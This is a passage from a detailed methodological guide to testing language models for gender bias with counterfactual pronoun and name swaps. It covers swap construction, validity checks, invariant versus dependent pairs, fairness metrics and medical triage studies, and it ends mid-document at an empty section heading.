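Gautam and colleagues found that mentioning a second person with a different pronoun can lead a model to choose the wrong pronoun for the first. Swapping only one person's pronouns can therefore affect the result by changing whether the two people's pronouns match. Swapping everyone's pronouns preserves whether they match but changes the pronouns of more people. A tester with the resources can run both versions and check whether the results agree.

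### Names, titles and other nouns

If a swap changes the pronouns but not the names, Elizabeth becomes "he". The 2018 word-list study avoids this by leaving gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, so it doesn't swap named people at all. *It's All in the Name* swaps the names too, pairing each with one that is about as common and as strongly associated with the other gender. Frequency matters because, as Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues point out, a model may assign "Tom" a higher probability than "Julius" simply because "Tom" appears more often in its training data.

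Names also occur inside other names. In *Dynaboard*, a platform for comparing language models, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of the restaurant chain Red Robin, which a swap can turn into "Red Kayla". To prevent this, they first ran a program that recognises names of organisations and other known entities, and skipped any example where it found one.

Other nouns need whole-word matching, or "manor" becomes "womanor". They also need their own plural and possessive forms, since adding an "s" to "man" gives "mans". Some words are gendered in only one of their senses. Draelos swaps "Count" and "Miss" only when they are capitalized, which leaves "I miss you" unchanged, but an instruction that begins "Count the tablets" would still become "Countess the tablets".

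Anyone writing a swap must also decide how far the word list should go. Draelos included clothes and adjectives, paired "beautiful" with "handsome", and changed "perfume" to "cologne" by hand. The new version of *Gatsby* turns a man with dried shaving lather on his cheek into a woman with lather on her ankle. This suits a literary experiment, but the same edit in a medical note would move a shaving cut to another part of the body. For a test, it is safer to swap only words that state a person's gender and leave words that are merely associated with it. Some copies will then describe unusual people, such as a man in a petticoat, which may affect a model's output.

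### Quotations, fixed phrases and shorthand

Demir and colleagues' program skips quotations, computer code, web addresses and email addresses. It also skips a list of fixed phrases such as "White House", because it swaps words for race as well as gender. A list for gender would need entries such as "Bachelor of Science". Skipping quotations makes sense when someone quotes a saying about a father, but if a medical note quotes a relative who said "she fell" about the patient, the quotation has to change with the rest of the note.

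Patients who write on Reddit often give their age and sex as "28F", which a program that only swaps whole words from a list will miss. The copy then describes a 28-year-old woman as "he". Gourabathina and colleagues told GPT-4o to change "28F" to "28M", and to change the separate gender field that some patient records have. A simple rule could replace an "F" after a number, but it would also turn a temperature of "101F" into "101M".

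### Removing gender

A swap compares men with women, so testing whether mentioning gender makes any difference requires a version that doesn't mention it. Gourabathina and colleagues made both swapped and neutral versions. The neutral version changes "66-year-old male" to "66-year-old patient" and "28F" to "28", removes the gender field, and replaces "he is" and "he has" with "they are" and "they have".

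Verbs are the main difficulty, because only those whose subject was "he" or "she" should change. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) rewrites "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" as "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up." "Grows" changes, but "is" stays because its subject is "dream". The program finds the right verbs with a parser, which analyses the grammar of a sentence. The parser missed the second verb in "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", which became "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark." Contractions are also ambiguous, since "she's" can become "they're" or "they've". *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) uses a tagger and a parser to distinguish the uses of "her" and "his", then a separate model to correct the grammar.

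On 500 test sentences, the program by Sun and colleagues got 0.63% of the words wrong, compared with 12.4% if every sentence had been left unchanged. Each sentence mentioned only one person, which made the task easier. Both the program and a model trained on its output made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones, partly because "her" was hard to resolve. If a tester's rewriting program has the same weakness, it will leave more errors in women's texts than in men's, and the difference may look like bias in the model under test.

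A gender-neutral version usually changes more words than a swap does, and "they" can also refer to several people. In "The nurse told the patient they could leave", it's unclear who may leave. Gautam and colleagues found that models were less accurate with singular "they" than with "he" or "she". If a model's answer changes, the change is therefore harder to interpret after removing gender than after swapping it.

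Some people use neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "ze". These take the same verb forms as "he" and "she", so agreement is not a problem. But each has its own set of forms, and spellings vary. Neopronouns are also rare in ordinary text, so a model may react to an unfamiliar word. Sun and colleagues did not include neopronouns in their program, but they argue that models should learn to understand and produce them.

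### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, "The German engineer is very skilled" can describe a man or a woman. In Spanish, changing the engineer from a man to a woman changes four of the six words, so "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". This example comes from *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019). Agreement rules also differ between languages; Hebrew verbs agree with the gender of their subject, for example, but the Spanish verb "es" does not.

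The method has four steps. A program first records each word's dictionary form and grammatical tags, and which words depend on which. It then changes the gender tag of one noun. Next, a statistical model infers which other tags must change, and finally another model produces the new word forms.

In the third step, the probability of a set of tags m is proportional to the product of φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ) over all pairs of linked words i and j. The factor ψ is large when the tags of two linked words agree as the language requires, so feminine "experta" becomes more probable once "ingeniera" is feminine. The factor φ equals a constant α > 1 if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if the tag changes, which makes unnecessary edits less probable. The program chooses the most probable set of tags.

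Zmigrod and colleagues tested this on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had rewritten by hand. Excluding the nouns the researchers changed deliberately, about 90% of the Spanish word forms and 87% of the Hebrew ones were right. But many words are right because they don't need to change. The simpler version of the model found only 74% of the tags that needed to change in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. Since the sentences averaged 37 words, many copies must have had at least one agreement error.

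Some of the misses occurred because the model had no information about which words referred to the same person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera" doesn't necessarily change "escritor", because two nouns joined by "and" can have different genders. A current language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it could also make unrequested edits.

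*Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) swaps the English sentence before translating it. This avoids writing agreement rules, but the translations may reflect the system's own stereotypes. For example, a system that never produces "la meccanica" can't supply the feminine half of a pair about mechanics.

### Checking the result

The easiest check is to swap the text back and compare it with the original. This finds one-way replacements and many inconsistent rules, but it misses some pronoun errors. For example, if a program wrongly turns "I gave her report to the surgeon" into "I gave him report to the surgeon", the reverse swap hides the error, because it always turns "him" into "her" and so restores the original sentence. The check doesn't work for neutral versions, because "they" could have replaced either "he" or "she".

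A second check is to count the changed words. For an English swap, a script can compare the two texts word by word and flag any changed word that isn't on the list and any listed word that didn't change. The *Gatsby* sentence about the dog and the Finnish woman has four gendered words ("him", "he", "woman" and "herself"), so the swap is incomplete if fewer than four words differ.

Looser limits let errors through. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues discarded an edit if it did not begin with the expected sentence about Jane, if it still contained "John", or if its vocabulary differed from the original's by more than 15%. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the edits passed, depending on which model had written the text, but an edit could pass and still be wrong. One edit changed "you forget something" to "you don't forget something", and its vocabulary overlapped with the original's by 96.9%. The edit that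 called Mr Trump "she" exceeded the limit, but mainly because GPT-3.5 had added unrelated text at the end.

A language model can also check swapped sentences. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* prompts a model for a one-word verdict on whether a swapped sentence is grammatical and factually possible. The prompt's examples label "The man is pregnant" as invalid but "she marveled at her energy" as valid, so a model that follows them will accept swaps that make it unclear whom each pronoun refers to.

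Someone still has to read a sample of the pairs. Ma and colleagues checked 122 sentences by hand and found that swapping explicit gender words had caused a problem in three (2.5%). With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 7%. If a model's flip rate is 4%, bad pairs could account for much of it. In one case, "Mothers should nurse at night" had become "Fathers should nurse at night". The grammar is fine and the right word changed, so neither the reverse swap nor the word count would reveal the error. It's best to start with the pairs on which the model's answer changed, since a bad swap there can count as a flip. Some of the other pairs should be read too, because an incomplete swap may have hidden a flip.

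## Deciding whether the output should stay the same

Even when a swap is complete and grammatical, it can change the correct answer, as with the sentence about mothers who nurse at night. A tester therefore has to decide whether the two texts should get the same answer before counting a changed answer as an error.

### From a person to a text

The formal starting point comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, whose definition requires the same prediction had the person belonged to another group. In symbols:

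P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

This must hold for every prediction y and every other group a′. A is the protected attribute, such as gender, and a is the person's actual group. X is everything else known about the person, Ŷ is the prediction, and U is the unobserved background factors that the attribute does not influence. A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′.

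To work out the right-hand side, one infers from the person's actual data what U probably was, sets A to a′, and then recalculates everything that A influences, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of one race, but only aggressiveness causes accidents. Suppose a driver's fondness for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3. If the same driver had belonged to another race, X would have been 2. An insurer that sets its price equal to X never looks at race, but its price is unfair because it charges this driver 3 and would have charged 2 if the driver had belonged to another race. A price of X − A is fair because the insurer would charge 2 in either case, although it has to use the driver's race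 to calculate that price.

A swap test on this driver would change A from 1 to 0 and leave X at 3. The first insurer would pass because its price would stay at 3, and the second would fail because its price would rise from 2 to 3. For both insurers, the swap test gives the opposite result to the definition.

Garg and colleagues narrowed the definition so that it could be applied to text. They write Φ(x) for the set of swapped copies of a text x. A classifier f is fair up to a tolerance ε if

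|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every copy x′ in Φ(x). With ε = 0.05, for example, the two probabilities may differ by at most five percentage points.

The narrower version is much easier to use because it needs no causal model of how gender affects people's lives. Kusner and colleagues concede that data can never fully confirm such a model. But the narrower version leaves unchanged everything else in the text that gender may have influenced, a limitation De-Arteaga and colleagues noted in the biographies they studied. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where changing the group properly also means changing the place of worship. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, add that for many texts it is unclear what it means to change one attribute and keep everything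 else the same.

### Pairs that call for different answers

Garg and colleagues' main example is a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely. Neither sentence is toxic, so the classifier is wrong about the first. The scores for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should differ, because people use the first as an insult and not the second. If a developer forces these scores to match, the classifier must either let the insult through or flag a harmless sentence. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals, and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

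Swapping gender pronouns can also change the correct answer. If a patient has missed two periods and feels sick in the mornings, changing "she" to "he" usually rules out pregnancy, the most likely explanation. The problem is easy to spot in that pair, but other pairs read naturally in both versions. "He gets up four times a night to urinate" is just as plausible with "she", yet a common cause in older men is an enlarged prostate, which most women can't have. In both examples the pronoun is only evidence about the patient's body, since a transgender man can be pregnant and a transgender woman can have a prostate.

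Insults can be asymmetric too. "You throw like a girl" is a familiar taunt, but "You throw like a boy" is not.

To avoid asymmetric pairs, Garg and colleagues focused on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. They reasoned that a comment that is harmless about one group will be harmless about most others. Because they substituted 50 identity terms, an occasional exception would have little effect on the average. A gender swap produces only one copy, so if that copy is an exception, the whole comparison is invalid. For example, "You throw like a boy" would pass the filter as non-toxic, but the swapped copy, "You throw like a girl", is a taunt.

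### Three labels

Demir and colleagues sort pairs of prompts into three types before testing. A pair is *invariant* if both prompts should get the same advice, in the same depth and tone. It is *dependent* if a correct answer needs the demographic information, and *agnostic* if an answer may reasonably use that information or ignore it. They list four reasons to call a pair dependent: one version is factually impossible, the answer must name different people, the demographic attribute changes a health or risk assessment, or the request is for a resource that differs between groups.

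Here is how the scheme applies to four prompts:

| Prompt, with the swap in brackets | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| My daughter (son) cut her (his) finger. How often should I change the bandage? | Invariant | The care is the same |
| A woman (man) of 30 has sudden pain low in her (his) abdomen. What could it be? | Dependent | The likely causes differ |
| My father (mother) has an enlarged prostate. What are his (her) options? | Dependent | One version is normally impossible |
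| What should I give my sister (brother) for her (his) birthday? | Agnostic | Suggestions may take gender into account or not |

The label depends on the question as much as on the person described. If the second prompt asked only how to book an appointment, the pair would be labeled invariant.

A flip rate measures bias only if the tester calculates it on invariant pairs. Dependent pairs are harder to score, because a tester can know that two answers should differ without knowing how. Under Demir and colleagues' scoring rules, an answer earns a high mark for using gender only if the judge can name a specific claim or recommendation that improves on a gender-blind answer. Changing the pronouns does not count, and a model loses marks for giving women more reassurance and men more technical detail.

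Of the 2,582 pairs in the dataset, 1,737 (67%) are invariant, 379 (15%) dependent and 466 (18%) agnostic. Among the pairs built from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, only 87 of 1,144 (8%) are dependent. These shares include race swaps, which outnumber gender swaps, so the figures for gender alone may differ. The shares also depend on the labelling rules, which were developed with domain experts and favour invariance. A language model assigned the labels under these rules. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default, and the model has to cite the specific content that would differ when it labels a pair dependent.

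Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels rest on value judgments that people could dispute. The scheme was also designed for requests to an assistant, and none of its four reasons for dependence covers the taunt about throwing. A tester working on another kind of task will need to add reasons to the list.

### Failing by ignoring gender

A model that ignored gender completely would pass every test on invariant pairs. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. One reason they give is that it is easy to change the group in a prompt and check whether the output changes. But some differences between groups are real. The US military draft has applied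 only to men, and Anthropic's Claude was wrong when it answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer picks out one of two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. DiffAware is the share of the first half on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. It divides the number of correct picks in the first half by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly picks a group in the second half. On one set, a model with 700 correct picks in the first half and 300 wrong picks in the second scores 0.70 on both measures. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on DiffAware, even though its answer never changes after a swap.

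Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Adding an instruction to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was once the instruction was added. A developer who uses such an instruction to reduce the flip rate may therefore make the model worse on dependent pairs.

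The benchmark pools gender with race, religion and other attributes in its scores and leaves out medical differences, so it can't measure how often models wrongly ignore gender in particular. Half of the sets concern values, such as whether more effort should go into recruiting an underrepresented group into an occupation, and people who reject the underlying value will disagree with the answer key.

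*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, on the value questions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had each model decide whether the case called for equal or different treatment before answering. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But DiffAware covers only the questions that call for a difference, and Wang and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging distinctions raise it while lowering CtxtAware, so these results are weak evidence of better judgment. Even correcting the model's first decision did not always improve its final answer.

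### Pronouns and substance in free text

For free text, Demir and colleagues express the requirement that only the substance stay the same as

p_θ(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p_θ(H(Y) = h | x′)

for every h. Here x and x′ are the two prompts, Y is the response of a model with parameters θ, and H reduces a response to its substance, which for Demir and colleagues includes its tone. The formula compares probabilities because a model can give two different answers to the very same prompt. Comparing one response from each side could mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of gender.

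No one can write H as a general formula, so Demir and colleagues used three language models as judges to score whether the advice would stay the same if the gender changed, whether the response assumed the same competence, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it added unrequested comments on gender. One of the models they trained failed clearly when asked about the role of a "male" and a "female" change management executive. It described the man's job as managing organisational change and added that gender doesn't matter, but it included bringing a gender perspective to every initiative in the woman's job.

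Less obvious cases are harder to judge. The three judges gave invariant pairs identical scores 81% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, so they would often agree by chance. When corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

Summaries of a woman's and a man's otherwise identical medical notes should list the same diagnoses and give them the same weight. Their pronouns should differ, so a tester can swap the gendered words in one summary before comparing the two. Any difference that remains needs an explanation. In translations into a language with grammatical gender, the words that agree with the person's gender must change as well. Sometimes the source text gives no gender. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", so there is no gendered word to swap, and Wang and colleagues recommend offering the user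 both translations.

### Does editing a word change a person's gender?

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) criticises the audit study, a method similar to the swap test. Researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of race, such as the applicant's name. Many social scientists interpret a difference in replies as the effect of race alone. Kohler-Hausmann argues that no such isolated effect exists. If race is a social status that grew out of slavery and segregation, it affects what everything else on the application means. For example, an employer may value the same high school diploma differently on a black applicant's résumé, because segregation left schools unequal.

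In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to sex. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women had applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal analysis assumes that sex influences the choice of department, but that one can change sex while holding that choice fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman. The objection also applies to text. "She took five years off to raise the children" and "He took five years off to raise the children" differ by one word, but many readers will draw different conclusions about the two people.

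Garg and colleagues answer that they change only words in a text and do not claim to change anyone's identity, so their intervention is well defined. Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) defends audit studies on similar grounds, arguing that the experimenter manipulates a signal of race, which is possible even if race is socially constructed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond in a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), that perceiving a person's race also changes how a decision-maker perceives the person's other features, so the effect of the signal has no clear boundary. They don't reject such tests, but want researchers to state openly their view of what fair treatment requires.

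Garg and colleagues are right about what a swap test measures. If a model's score drops when "he" becomes "she", the word caused the drop, whatever gender ultimately is. But this does not show that the drop is unfair. In the case of the parent who took five years off, that conclusion also requires assuming that an employer should treat the break the same way for mothers and fathers. Anyone who labels the pair "invariant" is making that assumption. Kohler-Hausmann similarly argues that audit studies are persuasive because people already believe the matched applicants deserve the same response.

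### What invariance costs in accuracy

When gender is informative, a model that ignores it loses accuracy. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, using the pronoun raised accuracy from 62% to 84% on the uncertain biographies. Kusner and colleagues measured this loss by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students. A model that used all the information, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% higher. These models were fair for race and sex together, and sex was only weakly linked to the students' earlier grades and test scores, so we can infer little from these errors about the effect of ignoring gender alone.

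How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring the pronoun also depends on where it will be used. Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair model is the most accurate one on data free of the bias in the training set. For example, suppose a new set of biographies has the same mix of uncertain cases, but half of the people in each occupation are women. A classifier that labels every "she" a nurse and every "he" a surgeon is now right only 50% of the time, while one that ignores the pronoun is still right 62% of the time.

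This argument does not apply to ectopic pregnancy, because no change in society will make it equally likely in both sexes. A model that ignores the patient's sex will be less accurate, to the patient's detriment, so the pair should be labelled dependent. In hiring or lending, gender may stay statistically informative for a long time, but an institution can still decide that it should not count and accept the loss of accuracy that invariance brings.

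### Invariance and equal error rates

Equality of odds, another common standard of fairness, requires a classifier to be equally accurate for both groups among people who have a condition, and also among those who don't. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can meet this standard and completely fail a swap test, or the reverse.

A deliberately extreme example shows how. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have had heart attacks. The notes of 80 men mention only chest pain, and those of the other 20 only nausea. Among the women the numbers are reversed, with 20 mentioning chest pain and 80 nausea. Healthy patients mention neither, so false alarms don't arise. Three classifiers decide which notes are urgent:

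| Rule for "urgent" | Men found | Women found | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Chest pain in men, nausea in women | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Chest pain or nausea | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first classifier does not use gender, so it passes the swap test, but it misses heart attacks in four out of five women who have them. The second detects heart attacks in equal shares of men and women, but its decision about every heart attack patient flips when the pronouns change, because it counts each of the two symptoms for only one sex. The second is better for patients than the first, although it would rank last on a swap test. The third classifier does well on both standards, so they need not conflict.

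Anthis and Veitch identify situations in which Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a standard for groups. For example, it is equivalent to equality of odds when the outcome affected which cases entered the data. A tester who knows the data arose this way can check counterfactual fairness by comparing error rates between groups. This equivalence does not extend to the swap test, which leaves the symptoms in the note unchanged.

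## Measuring the change and separating it from ordinary sensitivity to wording

A tester with a set of correct, invariant pairs runs the model on both texts of each pair and compares the answers. Some answers will differ, but rewording or random sampling can also change answers, so a difference alone doesn't show that the model is responding to gender.

### Counting changed decisions

Suppose a model reads 100 patient notes, each in a "he" version and a "she" version, and decides whether the patient should come in to the clinic:

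| | "Yes" with "she" | "No" with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with "he" | 51 | 9 |
| "No" with "he" | 6 | 34 |

When "he" becomes "she", nine of the 100 decisions change from yes to no and six change from no to yes, so the flip rate is 15%. But the model calls in 60 of the men and 57 of the women, a net shift of only 3 percentage points.

An exact sign test shows whether the flips favour one gender more than chance would explain. It uses only the 15 pairs on which the decision changed and ignores the other 85. If gender had no consistent effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would occur with probability p ≈ 0.61. These results therefore give no reason to think that the model favours men. To reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the 15 flips would have to split at least 12 to 3. With ten times as many pairs and the same proportions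 (90 flips against 60), p would be about 0.02.

The sign test does not show whether 15% is a lot. If a model reversed its decision on every pair, with half the reversals in each direction, its net shift would be zero and its flip rate would be 100%.

The tester must measure each flip from the "he" version to the "she" version, whichever was the original. If half of the original notes were about women and the tester instead compared originals with copies, a consistent bias against women would produce equal numbers of flips in both directions.

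### Measuring changes in probability

The flip rate misses the first of these three changes in probability, although each is 10 percentage points:

| P(yes), "he" → "she" | Decision flips? | Change in log-odds | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | −1.21 | 0.021 bits |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | Yes | −0.40 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | Yes | +0.40 | 0.007 bits |

Garg and colleagues use the average gap, which for a gender swap is the mean of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs. All three pairs in the table have a gap of 0.10. In their own experiment, exchanging one identity term for another in short harmless comments changed a toxicity classifier's probability by 0.14 on average.

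The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group the model favours. The signed mean difference does, because it averages the changes from the "he" version to the "she" version with their plus and minus signs kept. It is zero for the last two pairs because the changes cancel. Changes that are only noise should cancel, but changes caused by a real bias can too, for example if a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for surgical ones.

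A signed mean can use probabilities or log-odds. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) uses log-odds because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If a model already gives "yes" a probability of 95%, changing the pronoun can raise that by at most five percentage points, so differences in probability understate the effect.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares all the answer probabilities at once, which is useful when there are more than two possible answers. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

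JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) · log₂(P(k)/M(k))

and the sum runs over the possible answers k. In the first pair of the table, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The two KL terms are 0.024 and 0.018, and their average is 0.021 bits. The scale runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for answers with no overlap. The divergence has no sign, so the second and third pairs get the same value although they favour different genders. It also doesn't reflect what happens to the patient. The pair with the largest divergence is the only one whose decision stays the same.

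A regression coefficient keeps the direction and can handle texts that started out with different genders. Let d be +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and let Δ be the change in log-odds. The regression fits

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

where ε is whatever β leaves unexplained. If a man's biography scores 0.4 lower after the swap and a woman's scores 0.6 higher, β is −0.5, so making a person female lowers the score by half a unit on average. Like any average, β can be close to zero when large effects in different kinds of text cancel.

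### Noise from sampling

A tester who sees only a chatbot's answers can't use most of these measures, and random sampling makes some answers differ by chance. Suppose the probability of a "yes" is 0.9 for both versions of a note. If the tester collects one answer to each, the two will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though gender has no effect. Taking the majority of three answers to each version lowers this to about 5%.

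For free text, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues built a correction for sampling noise into their FairPair method. The method starts with a prompt about John, such as one that introduces him as a man working as a doctor, and a copy about Jane. The model writes 100 continuations of each. GPT-3.5 then rewrites John's continuations to be about Jane, which prevents bias in the scoring tool from affecting the comparison. For example, a standard toxicity classifier rated an insulting sentence about a "white man" as 14% more likely to be toxic when the only change was replacing "white" with "black".

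The method then computes three averages. B is the average dissimilarity between one of John's rewritten continuations and one of Jane's. V₁ is the average dissimilarity between two of John's continuations, and V₂ between two of Jane's. The FairPair score is

F = B² / (V₁ · V₂)

A score near 1 means John's continuations differ from Jane's about as much as continuations of a single prompt differ from each other. For example, if B is 0.84 and both V₁ and V₂ are 0.80, F is 1.10.

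Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues measured dissimilarity by shared words and by sentiment in six models. The newest two, LLaMA-13B and InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions), had less raw bias B than the smaller models, but their continuations also varied less, so their F scores were higher. The difference between B and the sampling variability was statistically significant in every model except GPT-2. Continuations mentioned finance and technology more often for John, and family, hobbies and kindness more often for Jane.

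One weakness is that only John's continuations pass through GPT-3.5, and any rephrasing it introduces would make them differ from Jane's and raise B. Another is that the correction accounts only for randomness in the output. Even a harmless change to the prompt might alter the continuations more than running the same prompt again would.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

*Compared to What?*, by Zihao Yang and colleagues, addresses the second problem, separating the effect of gender from sensitivity to wording. A researcher can change the patient's gender only by changing words in the text, and every such edit also changes how common the words are, how they fit with their neighbours and how the text divides into tokens. Statisticians call this a compound treatment because it bundles gender with a change of wording, and either could explain a different answer. Changing "male" to "female",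 changing the pronouns and changing the name might also have three different effects, in which case there is no single "effect of gender" to measure.

Yang and colleagues therefore compare each swap with an edit of the same size that leaves gender alone:

1. Swap the text and work out what fraction of its tokens changed.
2. Have a language model (they used GPT-5.2) paraphrase the original while changing the same fraction of tokens, to within half a percentage point. If it hasn't succeeded after 50 attempts, use the closest attempt that doesn't change too much.
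3. Run the tested model on the original, the swapped copy and the paraphrase.
4. For each text, measure how far the output moved from the original to the swapped copy, and how far it moved from the original to the paraphrase.
5. Subtract the second figure from the first, and test whether the average difference is greater than zero.
6. If there are several tests, use a stricter threshold for each, so that chance alone rarely produces a significant result.

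In one example, a 28-year-old woman describes a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms after sneezing. The gender swap changes one of the 58 tokens, turning "28F" into "28M". The paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

For divergences, the test in step 5 is a paired t-test. A flip rate is a single number for the whole set of texts, so Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They draw a new set of texts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute both flip rates. They do this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the swap did not flip more decisions than the paraphrase. In the example of the 100 patient notes, where the swap flipped 15 decisions, the excess would be just one percentage point if paraphrases flipped 14.

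The edits being compared need to be similar in size, because heavier rewording changes more answers. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 medical cases at increasing levels, from 5% of the tokens to 60%. The share of changed answers about whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a heavily rewritten text would therefore make almost any model look unbiased.

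### Diagnosis and triage

The first experiment used 919 questions selected from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each question asked for a diagnosis, and gender was medically irrelevant in all of them. The experiment tested two smaller models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Flips after swap | Flips after paraphrase | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
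| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Compared with the baseline, the smaller model shows almost no gender bias, although 14.9% alone would look like strong evidence of it. The larger model is less sensitive to both edits, but the swap changed its answer on about 13 more questions than the paraphrase did. The divergence was also significantly larger after the swap (0.041 against 0.032, p = 0.016). So the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of gender beyond wording. The evidence for one in the larger model is weak, though, since neither p-value would remain significant after correction for the four tests in this experiment.

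Yang and colleagues then returned to the conclusion of Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style. Gourabathina's team had taken 100 cases, half summaries of cancer patients and half health questions from Reddit, and made four altered versions of each. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added uncertain phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", and one added colourful language such as "wow" and "really". GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the same three triage questions as in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Three medical students from a group of 36 also read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

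They measured stability with mutual information, which is how well the answer on the original text predicts the answer on the altered one. Clinicians scored significantly higher than the models on nearly every comparison. However, mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. In the example of the 100 patient notes, where 15 decisions flipped, it comes to 0.38 bits. A model that said yes to 99 notes and no to one, and gave the same answers on the altered notes, would score only 0.08 bits and wrongly appear much less stable.

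The models in MedPerturb were in roughly this position. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral, while the clinicians' answers were more mixed. A lower score for the models is therefore poor evidence that gender or style swayed them more than it swayed the clinicians.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 100 cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and added matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. Five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. None of the tests for swapping or removing gender was significant, and the gender swap flipped at most one extra decision in 100 on any question. The swap had no significant effect even when compared with adding an irrelevant sentence about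 a family member coming along to the appointment.

Correcting only for sampling noise would have led to a different conclusion. When Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to every prompt, swapping gender changed the 70B model's answers to two of the three questions by more than random variation could explain. Across all the edits, the change exceeded random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 had shown no significant effect against the paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is harder to pass, so the choice of baseline may not account for all 12.

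### Small shifts in a consistent direction

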